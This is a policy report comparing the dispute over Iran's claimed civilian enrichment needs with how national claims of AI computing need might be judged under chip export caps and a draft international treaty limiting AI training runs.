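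Iranian leaders say they sped up enrichment after 2018 in response to sanctions and the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal, not to build a weapon. On this view, Iran had a civilian plan, the United States wrecked the deal that was meant to support it, and Iran then used enrichment to bargain. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *The nuclear programme before June 2025* gives this account but agrees that enrichment to 60 percent is far above any civilian justification.

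The timing supports the Iranian account. Iran kept to the deal for a year after Trump left it, then broke the limits in a series of announced steps, citing the articles that it said allowed it to respond. In June 2022, after the IAEA's board censured it, Iran had inspectors remove 27 cameras and other monitoring equipment. In February 2026 it offered to dilute the 60 percent uranium, as a government would if it had made the material as a bargaining chip.

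It is harder to show that sanctions blocked the civilian plan. Salehi said in 2018 that the collapse of the deal would not affect the second and third reactors at Bushehr, and builders poured the first concrete for the second reactor eighteen months after the American withdrawal. The project had begun to fall behind schedule before the withdrawal. Site works were due by March 2016, but the AEOI asked for a delay over technical questions, including earthquake safety. Sanctions may well have made the reactors harder to pay for, since Iran was financing them itself.

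Iran's best example is its uranium purchases. The AEOI said in April 2017 that it had bought 360 tonnes since July 2015, more than two years' supply for Bushehr. If the deal had lasted, Iran might have built up the natural uranium stock it lacked in 2014.

Neither retaliation nor pretext supports the forecast, because under both explanations Iran was enriching for reasons other than fuelling power reactors. Both could be true, since a government can want the ability to build a bomb and also use that ability as leverage. American intelligence agencies judged in 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that Khamenei had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. This is evidence against a decision to build a bomb, but it does not rule out that Iran wanted the ability to build one. Retaliation probably best explains the timing of Iran's expansion, while pretext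 better explains why so little of the work went into reactor fuel.

### The fuel offers of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the Trump administration proposed a way to meet Iran's need for fuel without long-term enrichment in Iran. *U.S. proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing some enrichment* (Fassihi, Sanger and Swan) describes an outline under which the United States would help Iran obtain new power reactors and negotiate a shared enrichment plant run by countries in the region. Iran could enrich at low levels in the meantime, but would have to stop once it began to receive these benefits. Araghchi, by then foreign minister, answered that Iran did not need anyone's permission to enrich uranium.

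Israel attacked on 13 June, and the United States soon joined. In 12 days they destroyed or disabled almost 22,000 installed centrifuges, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025). After that, the two governments argued over what Iran might rebuild. In August France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the return of UN sanctions.

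When talks resumed in Geneva in February 2026, American negotiators wanted Iran to permanently dismantle Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. i24NEWS's *Iran to propose to US a temporary halt to uranium enrichment* relays a New York Times report that Iran was preparing to offer to pause enrichment for three to five years, then enrich to 1.5 percent for medical research. That level would have been an odd choice for meeting a medical need, because the Tehran reactor runs on uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent.

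Araghchi's 26 February proposal went well beyond this. Officials described it to the Arms Control Association, which had not seen the text. After a pause of several years, Iran would enrich to as much as 20 percent, with up to 30 cascades of IR-6 centrifuges, to fuel reactors it planned to build over ten years. It would not accumulate enriched uranium gas. Kelsey Davenport, the association's director for nonproliferation policy, thought the reactor plan was probably too ambitious (Davenport, 2026, *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*).

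Iran again cited future reactors, but to justify a much smaller plant. Thirty cascades of 166 machines each, the number used at Fordow, would hold about 5,000 IR-6s. These would supply about 18,000 SWU a year at the output Albright and colleagues assumed in 2022, or about 32,000 at the Institute's older estimate. US officials described the plan as five times the capacity allowed in 2015, which falls within that range.

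This still looks high for research reactors. The reactors on the longest list Iran was discussing in 2014 would have needed about 9,800 SWU a year, or roughly 13,000 if they all used 20 percent fuel. Iran may have had more reactors in mind. An earlier version of Davenport's analysis, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Negotiations with Iran* (2026), refers only to "planned reactors", which could include power stations. The April version specifies research reactors. Without the text of the proposal, nobody outside the talks can check the arithmetic as analysts did for Bushehr.

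Steve Witkoff, the US special envoy, rejected the basis of the request. He told reporters on 3 March that Iran had been hoarding seven or eight years' worth of fuel at the Tehran reactor and that its claim to need the reactor for medicine was a false pretence. He said the only other use for the fuel was to enrich it towards weapons grade.

Davenport replied that the IAEA had tracked this fuel and reported it publicly. It amounted to 45.5 kg of uranium enriched to 20 percent, already made into fuel assemblies, for a reactor that uses 5 to 7 kg a year. Some of it had come from Russia. This was much less than a bomb would take. Iran would also have had to turn it back into gas, and Israel had destroyed the plant that could do so. Iran also had a reason to keep several years' supply, because it had struggled to buy fuel in the past.

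She was right about the bomb risk, but Witkoff could have made a better argument about need. Iran had seven years' fuel in store for the Tehran reactor, so it had no urgent reason to enrich more for it. In February 2025 it also had 606.8 kg of nearly 20 percent enriched uranium in gas form, enough to supply the reactor for about a century at 5 to 7 kg a year. Iran had clearly not made all of this for the reactor, and it was using much of it as feed for 60 percent enriched uranium.

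Witkoff said that he also offered Iran fuel at American expense if it stopped enriching for ten years, and that Iran refused (TASS's *US offered Iran free nuclear fuel for 10-year uranium enrichment halt*). TASS cites a report by the American news site Axios that the fuel was for power plants, but Davenport says it was for research reactors. Witkoff said the Iranians called free fuel "an assault on our dignity", and he concluded that they only wanted to enrich.

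The refusal shows that Iran wanted more than fuel, which Iranian officials had never hidden. It is weaker evidence that they were lying about needing fuel, because they had good reason to doubt that the United States would deliver it. Trump had left the 2015 deal while Iran was complying with it, and the United States had bombed Iran in June 2025, during negotiations.

Davenport adds that American fuel would have required a nuclear cooperation agreement, which Congress could block, and she found no sign that Witkoff had dealt with this. An offer to deliver several years of finished fuel before Iran gave anything up would have been a fairer test. Einhorn had suggested a similar offer for Bushehr in 2014.

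### The talks since the war began

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after the Geneva meeting. Trump said Iran would otherwise have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks. Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA, said his inspectors saw no structured weapons programme. Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, testified that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capacity since the previous June.

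In April the White House still called enrichment in Iran a "red line", but in May Trump indicated that he could accept a 20-year suspension with a "real" guarantee, according to *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran* (Weiss, 2026). Iranian officials spoke of three to five years in February and reportedly offered up to 15 in May. In 2014 Iran had tied its timetable to the end of the Russian fuel contract, but none of the periods discussed in 2026 seems to match a date on which a reactor would need fuel.

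Ynet's *US-Iran talks narrowed to four nuclear issues before attacks* (2026) reports that by June the talks had narrowed to four issues: limits on enrichment, the stock of enriched uranium, the dismantling of sites, and short-notice inspections. The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire that month, but according to Araghchi, fighting resumed 15 days later.

In October JD Vance, the US vice president, told Reuters that Iran must make a "meaningful" reduction in its enrichment capacity. The term was as imprecise as "practical needs" had been in 2013. Reuters noted that he could have meant the level of enrichment, the output or the number of sites. It added that any cut would probably be measured against Iran's capacity before the bombing, since Iran was not known to be enriching at all. The plan that Iran brought to Geneva, as US officials described it, would already have cut capacity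 by more than half from the 58,763 SWU installed in February 2025.

By then the uranium enriched to 60 percent mattered more than the missing centrifuges. Grossi had said in March that the IAEA believed a little over 200 kg of it was still in tunnels at Isfahan. Iran had not let inspectors back into the bombed sites, although they could still visit others. Esmaeil Baghaei, the Iranian foreign ministry's spokesman, said in November that the IAEA had recently made a routine inspection at Bushehr, according to the news site Lebanon24.

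Iranian negotiators met Qatari mediators in Doha at the start of November to discuss Iran's seven-step plan from September for reopening the Strait of Hormuz and ending the American naval blockade, according to *Iranians have left Doha talks, draft proposal for US deal being circulated* (2026). On 5 November a senior Iranian official told Reuters that Iran had also sent Washington a nuclear proposal through Qatar, but would discuss it only after the United States met seven demands, including lifting sanctions and paying war reparations (*Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar*, 2026).

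A day later, Iranian and Qatari officials said instead that Iran was reviewing proposals from Qatar (Business Standard's *Iran reviewing Qatar's proposals on nuclear deal with US amid war*). Neither account gives an enrichment capacity, so it is unclear whether Iran was still basing its request on planned reactors.

It is also unclear who in Tehran has final authority. In 2014 and 2018 Khamenei publicly set the figure and the AEOI later explained it. In November 2026 Mohsen Rezaei, whom Reuters calls Iran's top security official, announced the conditions for talks, while Araghchi and Baghaei explained the nuclear position. The secretary of the Supreme National Security Council repeated that Iran would not send its enriched uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

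On 9 November Weiss relayed an unconfirmed report by the Saudi channel Al Arabiya that Washington had agreed to let Iran enrich uranium at home to 3.67 percent, the limit in the 2015 deal. Such a concession would matter to Iran mainly as recognition of its right to enrich. Uranium enriched to that level would suit the redesigned Arak reactor, if Iran finishes it, but not the Tehran reactor or Bushehr.

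Later in the month, Al Arabiya reported that the talks had stalled, with Washington demanding written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its uranium stockpile and not resume enrichment. Either the United States had withdrawn the concession or had never made it. Araghchi said Iran would negotiate over the 60 percent uranium but would not let it leave the country. He thought the two sides could find a fair formula on enrichment as part of a wider settlement, according to the Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*.

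## National claims of computing need under a cap on AI

Governments may one day argue about AI chips much as Iran and the six powers argued about centrifuges. A data centre that runs AI models for the public can also train new ones, so chips that a state requests for its economy could also be used to build more powerful AI. Under a cap on chips, a government could argue, as Iran did, that its civilian needs require more. The United States nearly imposed such a cap in 2025, and researchers have drafted a treaty that would go further.

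### The US country limits of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, the US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion rule, a set of export controls on advanced AI chips. Eighteen close allies could keep buying the chips freely. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect to be refused. Every other country got the same allocation for 2025 to 2027. The text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) sets it at 790 million units of "total processing performance", equal to about 50,000 Nvidia H100s, then the standard chip for AI work. Each buyer could also order about 1,700 H100s a year outside the allocation.

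India and Yemen had the same computing limit, so it can hardly have been based on an estimate of what either needed. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, found an "implicit assumption" that the capped countries needed less computing because few had ever been serious contenders in AI. It objected that telling a country it was never going to win is very different from forbidding it to try.

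Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were among the capped countries. Members of the European Parliament complained that the limits split the single market into tiers, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, thought the quotas treated AI like a strategic weapon whose stockpiles governments must control.

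Few of these complaints were about a present shortage. PISM, a Polish foreign-policy institute, judged in *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* that the short-term consequences for Poland were minor. An analyst told Euronews (2025) that Portugal would not buy big data centres yet but might in five years. Khamenei had also based his figure on future need.

CSIS also warned that the cap would shrink as chips improved, from 50,000 H100s to about 13,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300s. The cap would have allowed fewer chips but the same total computing, because US officials had set it in processing performance. Reporters made a similar mistake when they converted Khamenei's SWU figure into a number of centrifuges. The cap would have tightened only relative to countries whose computing kept growing.

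The Commerce Department announced on 12 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls*. The 120-day compliance period for companies had not quite ended, so no government had to argue for a larger share while limits were in force.

### Permitted computing in a draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards AI far more capable than humans as a threat to human survival. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

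Scher and colleagues propose limiting the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, the computation that creates or modifies a model. States would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, and inspectors would have to approve those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared data centre.

The proposed treaty sets no ceiling on how many chips a member state may own. States could go on running existing models, and the treaty's technical body could exempt safe activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Inspectors would check what the chips were being used for. They might restrict the connections between chips, because training needs much faster links than running a finished model does. If inspectors could not tell what a data centre was doing, its operator would have to switch the chips off.

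*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes first excluding computers too weak for a large training run, then verifying that nobody is using the rest for one. Inspectors can learn from this how a country uses its chips, but not how many it will need.

Need does play a part in the draft treaty's article on chip production. The United States and China could jointly limit the world's yearly output to allow "replacement of aging chips and modest expansion for approved applications". The limit would also prevent stockpiles that could help a state build superintelligence quickly after leaving the treaty. Scher and colleagues thus combine need and breakout time, the standards over which Iran and the six powers disagreed. They do not explain how to measure "modest expansion" or which standard should prevail if the two conflict.

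Nobody seems to have compared national claims of computing need with the dispute over Iran's "practical needs". *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, by Brundage, comes closest. It compares inspection and breakout time in the two fields, and suggests that an AI breakout might take hours or less, but it does not discuss civilian demand. Scher and colleagues cite Iran only as a case in which national intelligence helped the IAEA. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) treated the 2015 deal as a model for tying a state's activities to "demonstrable civilian requirements", but only for nuclear fuel. The comparison that follows is therefore this report's own inference from the two cases.

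### An illustration: chips for 50 million users

Suppose a government wants enough chips to give 50 million people an AI assistant. The inputs in this example are invented. Each person uses 20,000 tokens a day, where a token is a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes. The model performs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. Each chip is rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the same as an H100, but reaches only 30 percent of that in practice.

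50 million × 20,000 = 10¹² tokens a day

10¹² × 2 × 10¹¹ = 2 × 10²³ operations a day, or 2.3 × 10¹⁸ a second

2.3 × 10¹⁸ / (0.3 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 7,700 chips

The next table changes the assumptions one after another, keeping each earlier change.

| Assumption | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 7,700 |
| Three times as many tokens | 23,000 |
| A model five times as large | 116,000 |
| Chips working at 10 percent of capacity | 350,000 |

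A planner could defend any of these changes. People who have AI write software use far more tokens than people who ask it an occasional question, and chips may sit idle at night. But the last total is 45 times the first, while different assumptions about tails and fuel changed the estimate for Bushehr by less than a factor of two.

The starting case would fit easily within the US allocation of 50,000 H100s. The last case would exceed even the 320,000 that, according to CSIS, a specially approved company could have installed at most in a capped country by the end of 2027. On the starting assumptions, Poland's 37 million people would need about 5,700 chips, a little over a tenth of its allocation. Under the same assumptions, 50,000 chips would serve less than a quarter of India's population.

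The government could also use these chips for training. At 40 percent of capacity, the smaller fleet would perform about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. CSIS puts the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 10²⁵ operations. The times below also assume 40 percent of capacity.

| Size of training run (operations) | 7,700 chips | 350,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴, the most Scher and colleagues would allow | under 4 days | 2 hours |
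| 10²⁵, about GPT-4's level | 37 days | 20 hours |
| 10²⁶, the frontier as the US rule defined it, according to CSIS | about a year | 8 days |

These are minimum times because they assume fast connections between all the chips, which a fleet built to serve the public might not have. The country's users would also lose their assistant in the meantime. Still, the pattern resembles Bushehr's, since a country could use even a modest civilian fleet to break the proposed treaty within a week.

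Washington had wanted Iran to be a year away from having enough uranium for a bomb. If the danger from AI begins just above 10²⁴ operations, a one-year margin would allow about 80 chips, enough to serve half a million people in the example. If it begins at 10²⁶, the margin would allow about 7,900 chips, enough for all 50 million. Whether civilian need conflicts with safety therefore depends largely on where the danger begins. The negotiators in Vienna had a good idea of how much uranium a bomb took, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the equivalent threshold for AI.

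Civilian use of AI might itself become dangerous. Scher and colleagues would let states run existing models because, as of August 2025, they did not obviously seem able to help much in creating superintelligence. They warn that monitoring would become harder if models improved before a treaty came into force. Unlike burning fuel at Bushehr, which does not enrich uranium, ordinary use of AI models might come to speed up AI research, so even a fleet of chips that never trained a model might pose a risk.

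### Why computing need has no fixed size

A country's claim of computing need would be harder to check than Iran's claim of enrichment need, mainly because an economy has no fixed demand for computation. Analysts could check Iran's figure for Bushehr against the reactor's known fuel demand. But people use more AI when it becomes cheaper or better, and a company can always have a model spend longer on the same question. An inflated claim might still look suspicious, but it could not be ruled out on physical grounds.

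Efficiency gains also change the amount of computing needed from year to year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to train a model of a given ability fall by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, the smaller fleet could repeat the results of its 100-day training run in under four days. Partly for this reason, Scher and colleagues would ban much of the research behind such gains. The number of chips needed to serve 50 million people might fall if each answer took less work, or rise if people wanted larger models. The enrichment needed for a bomb, by contrast, was the same in 2026 as in 2014.

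### Four choices in judging a claim

| Choice | Iran, 2013 to 2015 | US rule, 2025 | Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who calculates need | not specified; both sides had to agree | no one; US officials set one limit for all capped countries | no method; the United States and China must agree on production limits |
| For what date | disputed; Iran looked to the early 2020s | 2025 to 2027 | none given |
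| Whether outside supply counts against need | disputed | no; approved foreign companies' chips came on top | not specified; cloud access allowed |
| What triggers an increase | dates fixed in 2015 | security conditions and government assurances | replacement and "modest expansion" |

Iranian officials usually gave only the total capacity they said they needed. Their example suggests that whoever judges a claim should also ask for the inputs behind it. A government asking for chips could state its expected users, tokens, model size and rate of use, so that others could challenge each number and inspectors could check some of them. Under the draft treaty, operators might have to declare what their chips were running and let inspectors rerun it, which would show current use fairly well.

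However, an inspectorate could not settle the political question. Brundage observes that Iran was bombed even though hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about it.

Iran's reactors came years late or not at all, which seems to favour discounting forecasts of need heavily. But this could be the wrong lesson for computing, where demand can grow very fast. CSIS cites a projection that Malaysia's data centre capacity would rise from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of that, so a Malaysian claim based on planned data centres would have included Chinese demand.

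The better reason to count only near-term need is that a state can buy chips much faster than Iran could develop centrifuges. Chips also last only a few years, so there is little point in granting them now for a need eight years away. The US rule's three-year period seems more sensible. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that ran the rule, declined to set later allocations because the industry and security needs were changing (BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*). Iran's argument about lead time applies better to chip factories. Scher and colleagues would be stricter with factories, since a state could build a chip industry while in the treaty and then leave.

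If data centres abroad served a country's users, other governments could argue that it needed almost no computing capacity of its own, just as the six powers argued that Iran needed almost no enrichment for Bushehr because Russia supplied the fuel. US officials were more generous in 2025 and did not count chips against a capped country's allocation if approved American or allied companies had installed them there. Scher and colleagues would let even states outside the treaty rent monitored chips, although they mention a ban as an option.

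But a country that relies on foreign cloud services is more exposed than one that imports fuel. Einhorn suggested storing several reloads of fuel at Bushehr, but computation can't be stored, and a provider can cut off a customer immediately. The supplier may also want the customer to stay dependent. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails". Iran refused free American fuel in 2026, and some governments would probably refuse cloud access for similar reasons. CSIS suggested that some capped countries might together build their own mid-level AI technology to reduce their dependence on Washington.

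It might help if the country owned a sealed reserve of chips, which it would keep switched off under inspection unless its provider failed. Glaser and colleagues had proposed storing centrifuge parts in much the same way. But a government could start finished chips far sooner than Iran could have assembled centrifuges from stored parts.

The US rule let governments and companies obtain more chips without showing that they needed them. According to Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025), a government could double its cap by aligning its policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States. Companies could obtain more by meeting security requirements. These were tests of trust, and Hibbs would similarly have made the growth of Iran's enrichment capacity depend on its cooperation.

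A test of need would probably have to be based on measured use, allowing more chips once approved work took up nearly all the capacity of the existing ones. A government could easily exploit this by running a larger model than its users required and reporting that its data centres were full. Inspectors who reran the work would find the report accurate. Setting fixed dates for increases, as in the 2015 deal, would avoid this problem. But the number of chips allowed would then rise on schedule even if efficiency gains had already made the existing chips more dangerous than the parties expected.
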